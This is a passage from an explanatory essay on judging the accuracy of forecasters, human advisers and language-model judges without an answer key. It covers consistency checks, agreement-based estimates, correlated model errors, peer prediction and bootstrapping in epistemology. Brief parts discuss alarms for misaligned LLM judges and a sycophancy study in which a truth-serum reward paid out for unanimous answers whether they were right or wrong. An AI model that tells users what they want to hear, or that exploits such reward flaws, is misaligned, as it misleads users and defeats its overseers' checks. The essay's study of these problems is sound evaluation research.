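The 0.92 correlation is the highest of many calculated from a small group of forecasters, so it probably overstates the link between consistency and accuracy. On the news questions, forecasters who did worse on the negation check were, if anything, slightly more accurate. Paleka and colleagues attribute part of the overall correlation to better models being both more consistent and more accurate. Even a strong correlation would only help a tester rank forecasters, not determine how accurate the best one is. Finding the correlation also required questions with known outcomes.

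Making a forecaster more consistent doesn't necessarily make it more accurate. Paleka and colleagues adjusted GPT-4o-mini's forecasts to remove contradictions that a trader could exploit. This reduced violations on the targeted checks but didn't reliably improve accuracy or performance on other checks. Training for accuracy may more reliably improve consistency. Andrews cites a 2025 study by Chandak and colleagues in which training a model on the outcomes of forecasts also reduced its violations, although the training didn't target consistency. We'd expect this pattern, since true probabilities are always consistent with one another and false ones can be too.

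It is unclear how far newer models have solved the problem. In *LLM-as-a-Prophet* (2025), most of the models tested did very well on two consistency checks. One tested whether they gave Bitcoin at least as high a chance of ending 2026 above $200,000 as above $220,000. But in *Logically Consistent Accurate Forecasts*, Yuan, Alur and colleagues (2026) still found many contradictions when they gave GPT-5.1 a search tool and asked it related questions separately. The probabilities it gave an event and its opposite should add up to 1, but the total was typically off by about 0.2.

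Yuan and colleagues also show why such contradictions are hard to repair. Suppose a model gives a candidate a 40% chance of winning by at least one percentage point and a 50% chance of winning by at least five. The larger win can't be more likely than the smaller one, and the smallest correction sets both chances to 45%. If the true chances are 50% and 40%, both forecasts improve. If they are 40% and 30%, the first forecast was right and the correction makes it wrong. This kind of correction always reduces the total squared error, in this case from 0.040 to 0.025, but it may worsen the forecast that matters.

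Applying this correction to GPT-5.1's forecasts removed every violation but improved the Brier score on the original questions by only 2.8%. Having a language model without special training reconcile the forecasts also removed every violation but made the score 4% worse. Averaging ten separate runs on the same question improved the score by 6.6%, presumably because the random errors partly cancelled out. But it left more than half of the contradictions between related forecasts by one measure and almost half by the other.

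Yuan and colleagues got their best results by training a smaller model to revise each forecast after reading the reasoning behind all the related ones. This improved the Brier score by 9.3% and reduced consistency violations by 82–90%. When they left out the reasoning, the improvement fell to 2.7%. The contradictions showed that some forecasts were wrong, but the model needed the evidence behind the forecasts and training on past outcomes to make them substantially more accurate.

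## Can several judges reveal who is accurate when nobody has the answers?

A system that keeps giving the same answer may only be repeating a mistake. Agreement between different judges can be better evidence, because judges who make different mistakes agree less often when they are wrong. If their mistakes are unrelated, a tester can work out each judge's accuracy from how often the judges agree with one another, without knowing any of the answers.

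Dawid and Skene published the classic version of this method in 1979 and applied it to doctors' judgements. It assumes conditional independence, which means that for a given true answer, one judge's error doesn't change the probability that another judge is wrong.

### Three judges and three agreement rates

Suppose three judges answer the same yes-or-no questions. Each judge is equally accurate whether the right answer is yes or no, and their errors are conditionally independent. Two judges agree when both are right or both are wrong, so if their accuracies are p₁ and p₂,

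agreement rate = p₁p₂ + (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂).

If judges 1, 2 and 3 have accuracies of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.7, judges 1 and 2 agree on 0.72 + 0.02 = 0.74 of the questions. Judges 1 and 3 agree on 0.66, and judges 2 and 3 on 0.62. The tester sees only these three rates and has to infer the accuracies from them.

She first doubles each rate and subtracts 1, which gives c₁₂ = 0.48, c₁₃ = 0.32 and c₂₃ = 0.24. These numbers are useful because

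c₁₂ = (2p₁ − 1)(2p₂ − 1),

and likewise for the other pairs. Each bracket measures how far one judge is above chance, from 0 for someone who tosses a coin to 1 for someone who is always right. Multiplying c₁₂ by c₁₃ and dividing by c₂₃ cancels the brackets for judges 2 and 3:

(2p₁ − 1)² = c₁₂ × c₁₃ / c₂₃ = 0.48 × 0.32 / 0.24 = 0.64.

The square root is 0.8, so p₁ is 0.9. The same step for the other two judges gives 0.8 and 0.7.

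With 100 questions, the standard error of judge 1's estimated accuracy is about 8 percentage points, compared with 3 if the tester had an answer key, so without a key she needs about seven times as many questions for the same precision. If judges 2 and 3 happened to agree on 57 of the 100 questions instead of 62, the formula would put judge 1's accuracy at 102%.

The same step can test calibration. Suppose judge 1 is a system that reports either 90% or 60% confidence. The tester takes only the questions on which it reported 90% and finds agreement rates of 0.65, 0.60 and 0.62. The c values are 0.30, 0.20 and 0.24, so

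(2p₁ − 1)² = 0.30 × 0.20 / 0.24 = 0.25,

and the system was right on 75% of these questions, 15 points below its stated confidence. She then does the same for the questions on which it reported 60%. The other two judges don't have to report any confidence. Once she has an estimate for each level, she can also compute the area under the type 2 curve. But the assumptions now have to hold within each level, and each level has fewer questions.

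Dawid and Skene's model lets each judge's accuracy differ between questions whose answer is yes and questions whose answer is no. With three judges, the unknowns are six accuracies and the share of questions whose answer is yes, seven in total. Three judges can answer a question in eight ways (yes-yes-yes, yes-yes-no and so on), which gives seven independent proportions, enough to match the unknowns. Two judges give only three proportions for five unknowns. Hui and Walter showed in 1980 that two judges can still be enough if they judge two populations with different shares of "yes" cases and each judge's accuracies are the same in both, because this gives six proportions for six unknowns.

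Researchers usually fit the model with expectation–maximization, a procedure of repeated guessing. It starts with a provisional answer key, such as the majority vote, and scores each judge against it. It then works out a new key, giving more weight to judges who scored higher, and repeats the process until the answers and scores barely change. The result can depend on the starting guess. *When Does Consensus Beat Voting?* (He, 2026) tested a version that combines doctors' outlines of organs or tumours on scans. In simulated images, 95% of random starting points led to a solution that wasn't the best available. When the structure filled 5% of the image, the method's overlap with the true outline was 0.28 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.84 for a majority vote.

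Simple methods can still work well on real data. Jung and Lease (2012), in *Evaluating Classifiers Without Expert Labels*, studied ten programs that had each labelled 16,758 examples as relevant or irrelevant. For each example, they picked one program at random and treated its label as the correct answer. They scored all ten programs against the resulting answer key and averaged the scores over 1,000 such keys. They then compared these averages with scores based on 1,000 expert labels. The two sets of scores correlated highly on three of four performance measures, and this random sampling was typically as good as expectation–maximization. A high correlation helps tell better programs from worse ones, but the estimated scores could still all be too high or too low.

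### Reversed answers and shared mistakes

Agreement rates can't distinguish an accurate panel from one that gives the opposite answer to every question. Judges with accuracies of 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3 agree exactly as often as judges with accuracies of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.7, because reversing every answer leaves all the agreements unchanged. The formula has the same ambiguity, since the square root of 0.64 can be 0.8 or −0.8. The tester therefore has to assume that most of the judges are more accurate than chance. *Can We Trust This Evaluation?* (2026), which applies Dawid and Skene's model to language models, chooses the solution that agrees better with the majority vote.

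The assumption fails on questions that mislead most people. The students in Koriat's study agreed with each other equally often on ordinary and misleading questions, so a tester who knew only their agreement rates would have estimated their accuracy at about 69% on both.

Conditional independence is harder to justify than better-than-chance accuracy. Suppose judges 1 and 2 learned from the same faulty textbook. Their accuracies are still 0.9 and 0.8, but they are now both wrong on 8% of the questions instead of 2%, so they agree on 86% instead of 74%. Judge 3 is still independent of both. Then c₁₂ rises to 0.72 and

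(2p₁ − 1)² = 0.72 × 0.32 / 0.24 = 0.96,

which puts judge 1's accuracy at 0.99 instead of 0.90. The estimate for judge 2 rises from 0.80 to 0.87, while the estimate for judge 3, who didn't use the textbook, falls from 0.70 to 0.66. The method has rewarded the two judges for sharing errors and penalized the third for not sharing them.

Judges can also make related errors without having learned from one another, because some questions are harder for everyone. If half the questions are easy and half are hard, and three judges each get 95% of the easy ones and 55% of the hard ones right, each judge is 75% accurate, but the formula gives 82%. Separating the questions by confidence may reduce this error if confidence tracks difficulty.

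Sometimes the formula gives an impossible result, which reveals a problem. For example, if judges 1 and 2 agreed on more than 87.5% of the questions, it would put judge 1's accuracy above 100%. Corrada-Emmanuel (2023), in *Streaming algorithms for evaluating noisy judges on unlabeled data*, uses such results to reject groups of judges whose errors are too closely related. He contrasts this with scoring judges against the majority vote, which always produces a plausible figure, even when it is wrong. For groups that passed his checks, some estimates were within about 1% of the truth, but even small correlations between judges' errors remained a problem. A wrong estimate can also look reasonable, as 0.99 does in the textbook example.

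A fourth judge can reveal shared errors that would go undetected with three. If the judges' errors are independent, c₁₂ × c₃₄ should equal c₁₃ × c₂₄, because both are the product of all four judges' margins above chance. If judge 4 has an accuracy of 0.75, both products are 0.096 when all errors are independent. If judges 1 and 2 share errors as above, the first product rises to 0.144 and the second stays at 0.096. The mismatch could also mean that judges 3 and 4 share errors, and a fifth, independent judge would show which pair is responsible.

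*Unsupervised Ensemble Learning with Dependent Classifiers* (Jaffe, Fetaya et al., 2015) turned this comparison into a method for large panels. For each pair of judges, the method adds up the mismatches across all the other judges, then uses the totals to sort the judges into groups that share errors. The researchers tested it on data from a contest to find mutations in DNA, in which more than 100 programs had classified more than 100,000 cases. Without the answer key, the method detected strong dependencies that also appeared when the researchers used the key. *Dependence-Aware Label Aggregation for LLM-as-a-Judge via Ising Models* (2026) models the dependence directly, and argues that methods based on groups can miss the main patterns of shared error among language models.

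None of these comparisons will detect a source of error that affects all the judges in the same way. Suppose three judges answer every question by trying to recall what most people believe, and popular belief is right on 70% of the questions. They recall it correctly 90%, 80% and 70% of the time, and their lapses of memory are independent. Their agreement rates are again 0.74, 0.66 and 0.62, and the formula again gives 0.9, 0.8 and 0.7. But these figures now measure how well they recall popular belief. Judge 1 is right when she correctly recalls a true belief or misremembers a false one, so her accuracy is

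0.9 × 0.7 + 0.1 × 0.3 = 66%.

The other two are right on 62% and 58% of the questions. All three beat chance, so the assumption that ruled out the mirror image doesn't help. Adding more judges of the same kind doesn't help either, because the method finds whatever common cause best explains their answers. The tester needs other evidence that this cause is the truth.

### How people learn whose advice is good

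People face the same problem when they take advice and never find out who was right. They could use their own judgement as the second opinion and trust an adviser who agrees with them, especially when they are confident in that judgement.

Suppose a woman is right 90% of the time when she feels sure and 60% of the time when she doesn't. One adviser is right 80% of the time and another 60%, and their errors are independent of hers. When she is sure, she agrees with the better adviser 74% of the time and the worse one 58%, a gap of 16 points. When she is unsure, the rates are 56% and 52%, a gap of 4 points. If her confidence is informative, giving more weight to agreement when she is sure therefore helps her tell which adviser is better.

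Psychologists tested whether people do this, using a perceptual task with simulated advisers. When the advisers' judgements were independent of the participants' own, people correctly learned how accurate and how well calibrated the advisers were, with or without feedback. When the judgements were correlated, people's trust was distorted in predictable ways, and those without feedback trusted advisers differently from those who had it. We would expect this from the formula, because an adviser who shares all of a person's mistakes never disagrees with her, so she has no reason to notice his errors or her own.

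### What disagreement proves

A tester can draw some conclusions from disagreement without assuming that the judges' errors are independent. In the first example, judges 2 and 3 disagree on 38 of every 100 questions. At least one of them is wrong each time, so they make at least 38 errors between them. At least one judge must therefore be wrong on 19 or more questions, which means an accuracy of no more than 81%.

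*Logical Consistency Between Disagreeing Experts and Its Role in AI Safety* (Corrada-Emmanuel, 2025) extends this reasoning into a general method that lists every score the judges could have and removes those that contradict their observed answers. Suppose a judge answers "a" four times and "b" six times on a ten-question test. Before we see the judge's answers, there are 286 possible combinations of how many questions have the correct answer "a" and how many of each kind the judge gets right. Only 35 of them fit the observed counts. For example, if "a" is correct for seven questions, the judge can't have got three "a" questions and one "b" question right. Five of the six "b" answers would be wrong, so the correct answer to those five questions would be "a". Adding the three "a" questions the judge got right would make eight.

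The 35 remaining combinations include both a perfect score and a score of zero. If several judges agree on everything, the method can't rule out that they are all perfect or all wrong. Disagreement rules out some combinations, so the tester can build an alarm. She sets a minimum accuracy and checks every possible answer key. If no key lets all the judges meet the minimum, at least one of them is below it. *A logical alarm for misaligned binary classifiers* (2024) developed this method for yes-or-no questions, and *No-Knowledge Alarms for Misaligned LLMs-as-Judges* (Corrada-Emmanuel, 2025) extended it to language models that grade other models.

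In principle, such an alarm is never false, but it doesn't identify which judge failed. It also assumes that the questions have right answers. If they don't, the test may be at fault.

However, the worked example in the *No-Knowledge Alarms* paper is flawed. GPT-4 and a panel of researchers each graded 25 pairs of chatbot answers as "A is better", "B is better" or "tie". Corrada-Emmanuel concludes that no answer key would make both graders better than 50% accurate in all three categories. According to his table, the graders agreed on A for three pairs, B for ten and a tie for three. On two pairs, the first grader chose A and the second chose B. The first called the remaining seven pairs ties, while the second chose A for one and B for six.

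Suppose the right answer is A for the three pairs that both graders marked A, one of the two A–B splits and the tie–A split, a tie for the three pairs that both marked a tie, and B for the rest. Both graders are then right on 4 of the 5 A's and all 3 ties, while the first is right on 10 of the 17 B's and the second on all 17. Both are above 50% in every category, so the alarm shouldn't sound. When Corrada-Emmanuel compared the grades with human experts' votes, each grader did fall below 50% in one category, but the disagreements alone didn't prove it. The general principle still holds, but a limit enforced by logic alone may be too weak to catch judges who are doing badly.

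### How often language models make the same mistakes

Language models are convenient judges because a tester can ask many of them the same question at little cost. But they learn from overlapping texts, so they may share popular misconceptions as well as facts.

In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) tested 71 models on 14,042 multiple-choice questions with three wrong options each. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer about 60% of the time, compared with a third expected by chance. Models from the same company shared more errors, as did more accurate models, even when they came from different companies. On questions about Colombian law, *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) found that when models answered incorrectly, they chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. At least one of 15 models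 was right on 98.4% of the questions, but the majority vote was right on only 84.3%, less than the best single model's 90.5%.

Some researchers convert shared errors into a number of independent votes. If n judges' errors have an average correlation of ρ, the panel is worth about

n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

independent judges. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, asked nine models from seven families whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. *SynthAVE* (2026) used 21 combinations of models and prompts to check labels for online shopping. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, had models choose the better of two responses, using ten judges built from five small open models and a separate panel of GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5.

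| Panel | Judges | Average error correlation | Independent votes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kohli | 9 | 0.39 | 2.2 |
| *SynthAVE* | 21 | 0.36 | 2.6 |
| Hossain and colleagues, open models | 10 | 0.21 | 3.5 |
| Hossain and colleagues, GPT, Claude and Grok | 3 | 0.56 | 1.4 |

These figures measure how much independent information a panel contains, but don't directly predict how accurate its majority vote will be. The *SynthAVE* panel still did better than each of its members, whereas Kohli's panel matched its best member on one set of questions and did worse than it on two others.

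Even unanimous agreement was much weaker evidence than it would have been from independent judges. In Kohli's main test, all nine models gave the same answer to 319 of 1,000 questions and were right on 90.9% of them. Independent judges of similar accuracy would have been right on 99.99%. Dawid and Skene's method and a vote weighted by accuracy closed at most 11% of the gap between the panel's actual accuracy and the accuracy expected of independent judges. Kohli's answer key was the majority view of 100 people, so some of the models' "errors" may be defensible answers to ambiguous questions, but this is unlikely to explain the whole gap.

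Forecasts show a similar pattern. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) found an average correlation of 0.77 between the errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions, compared with a typical 0.1 to 0.3 between those of human forecasters. Some correlation is unavoidable, because all forecasters miss events that nobody could have foreseen.

The three-judge formula could badly overestimate the accuracy of the three leading models in Hossain and colleagues' study. On one set of comparisons, the models were 92% accurate on average with an error correlation of 0.56. If all three matched these averages, each pair would agree about 94% of the time, and the formula would put their accuracy at 97%. On a second set, about the safety of responses, their average accuracy was 71% and the error correlation was 0.60. Under the same assumption, each pair would agree about 84% of the time, and a tester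 using the formula without an answer key would estimate their accuracy at 91%.

The same problem arises when one trusted judge serves as the answer key. Resnick, Kong and colleagues (2021), in *Principled Evaluation with Human Labels*, describe a key that is right on 90% of items and a system that agrees with it on 90%. The system could be perfect and disagree only where the key is wrong. It could also be 80% accurate, if it repeats all the key's errors and makes an equal number of its own. Kim and colleagues found this kind of error when they used one language model's answers to mark another's. This overstated the accuracy of weaker models, which got credit for sharing the marker's mistakes, and understated the accuracy of stronger models, which lost credit for avoiding them.

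A tester can try to choose judges with fewer errors in common. In Hossain and colleagues' study, leading models shared few errors with small open models, so combining six leading models with five open ones raised the number of independent votes from 1.9 to 3.8. But the open models also made more mistakes. The mixed panel's majority vote was right on 91.5% of the first set of comparisons, slightly less than the 93.3% for GPT, Claude and Grok alone.

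In *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, Tieman and Markou (2026) suggest choosing models by how differently they write. They measured this by compressing pairs of models' responses to open-ended prompts with a program like those that make zip files. If two texts compressed together take little more space than one compressed alone, they share many patterns. Across 38 models, agreement on wrong answers exceeded chance by about half as much in the most different pairs as in the most similar pairs. This measure doesn't need an answer key, but the association was modest, and even the most different pairs shared more errors than expected by chance.

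Hossain and colleagues recommend using a small set of examples with trusted answers to measure the errors the judges share before relying on the panel. This works if the errors on the trusted examples resemble those on the remaining questions. Testers make the same assumption when they apply calibration results from checkable questions to uncheckable ones.

### Rewarding honest reports without the answer

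So far, the tester has assumed that the judges answer sincerely. But a judge may say what she thinks others want to hear, so researchers have looked for ways to reward honest answers.

A scoring rule such as the Brier score, where lower is better, rewards forecasters for reporting what they believe. A forecaster who believes an event has an 80% chance expects a score of 0.16 if she says 80% and 0.20 if she says 100%, so she should say 80%. But the tester can't calculate the score without knowing whether the event happened.

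Paying judges for agreeing with one another would be a poor way to get honest judgments. Suppose half of all products are good, and reviewers like 90% of the good ones and 50% of the bad ones. A reviewer who dislikes a product should still expect another reviewer to like it 57% of the time, so she would earn more by pretending to like it.

Peer prediction solves this by treating each review as a forecast of what another reviewer will say. If a reviewer says she dislikes the product, the scheme assigns her a forecast of 57% that the other reviewer will say they like it. If she says she likes it, the forecast is 76%. The scheme then scores her forecast against the other reviewer's actual report using the Brier score, where lower is better. A reviewer who dislikes the product expects a 57% chance that the other will like it, so she expects a score of 0.246 if she is honest and 0.282 if she lies.

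The scheme has two weaknesses. Its designer has to know how often reviewers like good and bad products, and a reviewer scores best by being honest only if the other reviewers are honest too. If all the reviewers agree to say they like everything, each gets a score of 0.059, much better than they would get by being honest.

Prelec's Bayesian truth serum, published in 2004, doesn't require the designer to know these probabilities. Each person gives an answer and also predicts what share of people will give each answer. An answer earns an information score of

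ln(actual share / predicted share),

where the predicted share is the geometric mean of everyone's predictions. People also earn points for predicting the shares accurately. Suppose 70% of people say that the capital of Australia is Sydney and 30% say Canberra. Those who say Sydney expect only 10% to say Canberra, while those who say Canberra expect 40% to. The predicted share for Canberra is then 15%, so the answer earns ln(0.30 / 0.15), or about 0.7. Sydney's predicted share is 80% and its actual share is 70%, so it earns about −0.1.

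Honest answers tend to score well because people reasonably treat their own opinion as evidence of what others think. Someone who believes the answer is Canberra will expect more people to give that answer than others predict, and so will expect it to earn a positive score. Prelec proved that honest answers are best when everyone else is honest, the group is large enough, and people reason correctly from the same background assumptions. *Mitigating LLM sycophancy with RL-based fine-tuning* (2026) notes his finding that the advantage of honesty shrinks towards zero when everybody already knows how common each answer is, or when people give the same answer for different reasons.

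The information that the truth serum uses to reward honesty can sometimes also identify the right answer. In 2017, Prelec and colleagues proposed choosing the answer that is more popular than people predicted. In the example, the average prediction for Canberra is 0.7 × 10% + 0.3 × 40% = 19%. The actual share is 30%, so the rule chooses Canberra even though most people said Sydney. This works because people who know the capital also know that many others get it wrong, while those who say Sydney don't expect much disagreement.

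The rule can also choose a false answer. Suppose 10% of people believe a conspiracy theory. Believers think 20% of people share their view, and everyone else thinks only 3% do. The average prediction is 4.7%, less than the actual 10%, so the theory is surprisingly popular and the rule selects it. The rule works when those who know the truth understand other people's mistakes better than other people understand them, but the tester can't confirm this from the answers and predictions alone.

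None of these schemes certifies that an answer is accurate. If all the judges believe that Australia's capital is Sydney, they can all answer honestly and be wrong. The schemes also depend on assumptions about how judges reason and what their goals are, which are uncertain for people and even more so for language models.

Results with language models are mixed. *Beyond Majority Voting* (2025) applied the surprisingly popular rule to models' answers and found it did no better than a majority vote. *Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision* (2026) used peer prediction to score Llama models with 8, 70 and 405 billion parameters. The only expert was Mistral 7B, which is about as large as the smallest Llama model. Scores were higher in subjects where accuracy was higher, and larger models scored better across 85 subjects. This suggests a weak model can help to rank stronger ones, but the scores don't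 show how often any of the models is right.

*Mitigating LLM sycophancy with RL-based fine-tuning* used the truth serum as a training reward to discourage a model from telling users what they want to hear. It describes a group of sampled responses that all gave the same answer, although the model had predicted some variety. Because the answer was more common than predicted, it received a generous reward, when complete agreement should have received none. If the predicted share had been 70%, for example, the reward would have been ln(1 / 0.7), or about 0.36, whether the answer was right or wrong.

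## Can a source of information establish its own reliability?

When judges on a panel disagree, at least one of them must be wrong. A single source of information can't be checked this way, so people may be tempted to use its own reports as evidence of its reliability. Philosophers have long asked whether this can work, mainly because people seem to have no other way of checking their own senses.

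### Checking eyesight by looking

In *Epistemic Circularity*, Alston (1986) asks how anyone could show that sense perception is reliable. The simplest argument uses a track record. Someone believes that there is a goldfinch outside the kitchen window, you find out whether she is right, and you repeat this for many such beliefs. But the obvious way to find out is to look out of the window yourself, which relies on perception. A camera doesn't help, since somebody has to look at the photographs. Even if ecology could predict where every goldfinch will be, its predictions would rest on earlier observations.

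Less direct arguments have the same problem. Perception helps us predict and control events, and different observers usually agree about what is in front of them. But we learn that a prediction came true by looking, and that other observers agree by listening to them.

Alston calls a source of belief "basic" if any otherwise convincing argument for its reliability uses premises drawn from that source. He finds it plausible that perception, memory, introspection and reasoning are all basic, though he doesn't claim to have proved it. Arguments for the reliability of a basic source are epistemically circular. For example, the premises of an argument that perception is reliable are only about what people believed and what was there. They don't include the conclusion, but anyone who accepts them already trusts perception in practice.

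### Ten readings of a fuel gauge

In 2000, the philosopher Jonathan Vogel described a case in which this kind of circularity seems plainly worthless. In the version in Barnett's *What's the Matter with Epistemic Circularity?* (2013), Roxanne has no idea whether her car's fuel gauge works and no other way to tell how much fuel she has. On the first day the gauge reads "full", so she believes that the tank is full and concludes that the gauge is right. The next day it reads "¼", and she reasons the same way. After ten days, she scores the gauge 10 out of 10 and concludes that it is reliable. Philosophers call this bootstrapping.

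She would have given the same score to any gauge. An accurate dipstick, a rod that shows the level of fuel in the tank, would have given different results:

| Gauge's real accuracy | Score against its own readings | Average score against the dipstick |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 10 out of 10 | 10 out of 10 |
| 70% | 10 out of 10 | 7 out of 10 |
| 0% | 10 out of 10 | 0 out of 10 |

Suppose Roxanne initially thinks the gauge is equally likely to be good (right 95% of the time) or bad (right 50% of the time). A good gauge has a 60% chance of scoring 10 out of 10 against the dipstick, and a bad one has a 0.1% chance. A perfect score should therefore make her about 99.8% sure the gauge is good. When checked against its own readings, either gauge is certain to score 10 out of 10, so her estimate should stay at 50%.

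Barnett also considers asking a source directly whether it is reliable. On an imaginary island, knights answer every yes-or-no question correctly, knaves answer incorrectly, and fools answer at random. A visitor asks a stranger whether he is a knight, and the stranger says yes. A knight would say yes truthfully, a knave would say it falsely, and a fool would say it half the time. If the three types are equally common, there is now a 40% chance that the stranger is a knight, 40% that he is a knave, and 20% that he is a fool. The answer makes it less likely that he is a fool, but doesn't help the visitor tell whether he is a knight or a knave.

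### What went wrong

One diagnosis is that Roxanne's procedure could not have counted against the gauge. Titelbaum, in *Tell Me You Love Me*, calls such a procedure a no-lose investigation. Before a no-lose investigation, a person is not justified in believing a claim, but she knows that the investigation will not justify her in rejecting it and that, if the claim is true, she will end up justified in believing it. Titelbaum argues that no correct theory of justification allows such investigations, apart from special cases such as memory loss.

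He gives the example of a king who hears an unreliable rumour that a visiting jester is a ladies' man. The king orders the jester to describe his conquests, telling the truth if the rumour is true and inventing convincing stories if it isn't. The rumour happens to be true, so the stories are too. If the king were justified in believing each story, he could infer that the rumour was true. But he had ordered the evidence himself and would have heard much the same thing if the rumour had been false.

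Vogel had doubted this diagnosis. He pointed out that the process by which I know I am conscious can't return any other verdict, yet it is surely reliable. Titelbaum replies that I always have justification for believing I am conscious, so the process doesn't take me from having no justification to having some. This seems right, but it narrows the diagnosis. A test that can't fail adds no support to a claim, although the claim may already have support from elsewhere.

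Barnett thinks Roxanne makes her mistake earlier, on the first day, when she believes that the tank is full. In his view, a person can trust a source only if she already has justification for believing that it is reliable. Asking a questionable source about its own reliability is not a special case, because she shouldn't trust it about anything else either.

Other philosophers would let her believe the readings but not conclude from them that the gauge is reliable. But it is hard to say where her reasoning should stop. If she is justified in believing both that the gauge reads "full" and that the tank is full, she can hardly refuse to believe that the reading is correct. And if she is justified in believing that all ten readings were correct, it would be strange for her to stay undecided about whether the gauge is reliable.

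Vogel proposed that nobody can use a rule for forming beliefs to establish that the same rule is reliable. Cohen (2010), in *Bootstrapping, Defeasible Reasoning, and A Priori Justification*, objects that if a rule can't establish its own reliability, it shouldn't be able to establish its own perfect record either. Jonathan Weisberg suggested instead that a chain of reasoning can't support a conclusion that its starting premises don't support by themselves. Cohen replies with the example of a person who tests her colour vision by looking at coloured cards and judging each one to be the colour it looks. Under Weisberg's restriction, she could know that a card looks red and is red, but not that its apparent colour matches its actual colour.

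Weisberg also argues that bootstrapping is a problem even for sources already known to be reliable, because a reader who knows that a newspaper is reliable might use its own reports to conclude that it is extremely reliable. Cohen answers that the reader's prior knowledge limits what she can infer. Suppose she knows that 90% of the newspaper's reports are true. She can reasonably believe each of ten reports, but if errors are independent, the chance that all ten are true is 0.9¹⁰, or about 35%. She therefore has no grounds for believing that the newspaper has a perfect record, and reading more of its reports won't give her any.

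### The case for trusting a source first

Barnett's requirement sounds reasonable for fuel gauges, because Roxanne could check hers with a dipstick. Applied to perception as a whole, it leads to the dilemma with which Cohen begins. If we must be justified in believing that perception is reliable before we can be justified in believing what we see, but can only get that justification by relying on what we see, then we are never justified in believing anything we see. James Van Cleve argues that any theory that rules out bootstrapping is open to this kind of scepticism.

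Defenders of basic trust reply that the requirement is too strong. Alston considers the principle that a person is justified in believing what her senses seem to show her unless she has strong reason for doubt, even if she hasn't first proved that her senses are reliable. If the principle is correct, she is justified in believing the premises of the track-record argument, so the argument, though epistemically circular, can justify the conclusion that perception is reliable.

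Alston's best argument against requiring more is that the requirement never ends. Suppose that seeing a tree in normal conditions justifies believing it is there only if one is also justified in believing that seeing in normal conditions is reliable. That adds a condition to the list. By the same reasoning, one would then need to be justified in believing that beliefs meeting the longer list are reliable, which adds another condition, and so on. At some point, meeting the conditions has to be enough without further proof that they are the right ones, and he sees no reason that point shouldn't come at the start. Many current theories of knowledge and justification allow epistemically circular arguments, according to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Circularity*.

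Alston claims only that circularity doesn't prevent a track-record argument from working, not that the argument succeeds. It can reassure someone who relies on her senses and wonders whether she has good reasons to, but it can't rationally persuade someone who really doubts them, because he won't accept the premises. No one can justify every premise, and every premise used to justify those, without eventually arguing in a circle.

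A fortune-teller could give the same kind of argument for her crystal ball by checking each vision against another look into the ball. The form of the argument therefore doesn't distinguish good sources from bad ones. Perception, unlike Roxanne's gauge, has many chances to go wrong in ways that people would notice. Someone with failing eyesight trips over steps and reaches for cups that aren't where she saw them. She discovers these failures through her senses, so the test is circular, but it can still reveal that her eyesight is unreliable. *Is Epistemic Circularity Bad?* argues that bootstrapping can be benign when done critically.

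Even the test with coloured cards gives some evidence that the person's colour vision is reliable. Cohen notes that if the colours had seemed unstable, she would have had a reason to distrust it. But the evidence is weak, because the cards would look just as stable if red things always looked green to her.

### A forecaster who is certain of her own calibration

Probability theory appears to offer a better guarantee. In *The Well-Calibrated Bayesian* (1982), Philip Dawid proved that a coherent Bayesian forecaster must be certain that she will be calibrated in the long run.

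Suppose a forecaster states the probability of rain every evening and finds out the next day whether it rained. She has a coherent set of probabilities for every possible sequence of wet and dry days, and each forecast is her probability of rain given all the weather so far. Forecasters who update their beliefs this way are called Bayesian. Suppose also that she gives rain a probability of about 70% on infinitely many days. Dawid's theorem implies that she must assign a probability of 1 to it raining on about 70% of those days in the long run. She must be equally certain that the share of rainy days will match her average forecast over any other infinite selection of days, such as Mondays or days after a storm, as long as the rule for selecting a day uses only information available before its weather is known.

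A rain forecaster who judges her forecasts by her own probabilities will find none of them too high or too low on average. Sometimes it rains when she thought it unlikely or stays dry when she thought rain likely, but she expects these errors to cancel out. Over 100 days, she expects the gap between her average forecast and the share of rainy days to have a standard deviation of at most 5 percentage points.

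The theorem depends on her learning the outcomes. Suppose she thinks there is a 50% chance that it rains every day on some remote island and a 50% chance that it never does. If she gets no reports from the island, she will forecast 50% every day. She knows that the true share of rainy days is either 0% or 100%, so she is certain to be badly calibrated. If she gets reports, she will know the answer after one day, and all her later forecasts will be right. So when questions have no answer key, even the forecaster herself may no longer be certain that she is well calibrated.

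Even when she learns the outcomes, her certainty is no evidence that she is calibrated, because it follows from her own probabilities whether or not they fit the world. One forecaster might believe that every day has a 90% chance of rain, regardless of the weather on other days, and another might put the chance at 10%. Both are coherent, so both must be certain of being calibrated. If it rains on half the days, both will always be off by 40 percentage points. After 500 wet days out of 1,000, the first forecaster must still say 90% and still be certain that she will be calibrated in the long run. Dawid himself wrote of the theorem's "destructive implications" for the idea that coherence is enough.

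A more open-minded forecaster would change her forecasts after so many dry days. But for any forecaster, we can describe weather that makes her forecasts badly calibrated. Suppose it stays dry whenever she gives rain a chance of 50% or more, and rains whenever she gives it less. This doesn't violate the theorem, because she gave sequences like this a probability of zero in advance.

Gordon Belot used topology to strengthen this point in *Failure of Calibration Is Typical* (2013). Whatever the weather has been so far, some further stretch of weather would upset the forecaster's calibration, and a topologically typical sequence contains such stretches repeatedly. In *Bayesian Orgulity* (2013), he argued more generally that Bayesian theories impose a kind of arrogance by requiring people to be certain of eventual success even where failure is typical.

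Defenders of the Bayesian approach have replied that "typical" in Belot's sense doesn't mean likely. In a topologically typical sequence of coin tosses, the share of heads never settles down but keeps swinging between almost none and almost all, which nobody should expect of a fair coin. Cisewski, Kadane and colleagues argued in 2018 that Belot's standard of modesty would itself require extreme beliefs about such frequencies. Adam Elga pointed out in 2016 that Bayesians' certainty that their opinions will converge on the truth depends on countable additivity, the assumption that the probability that one of infinitely many mutually exclusive possibilities is true equals the sum of their separate probabilities. Bayesians who don't accept this assumption as a requirement of rationality can be less than certain of convergence.

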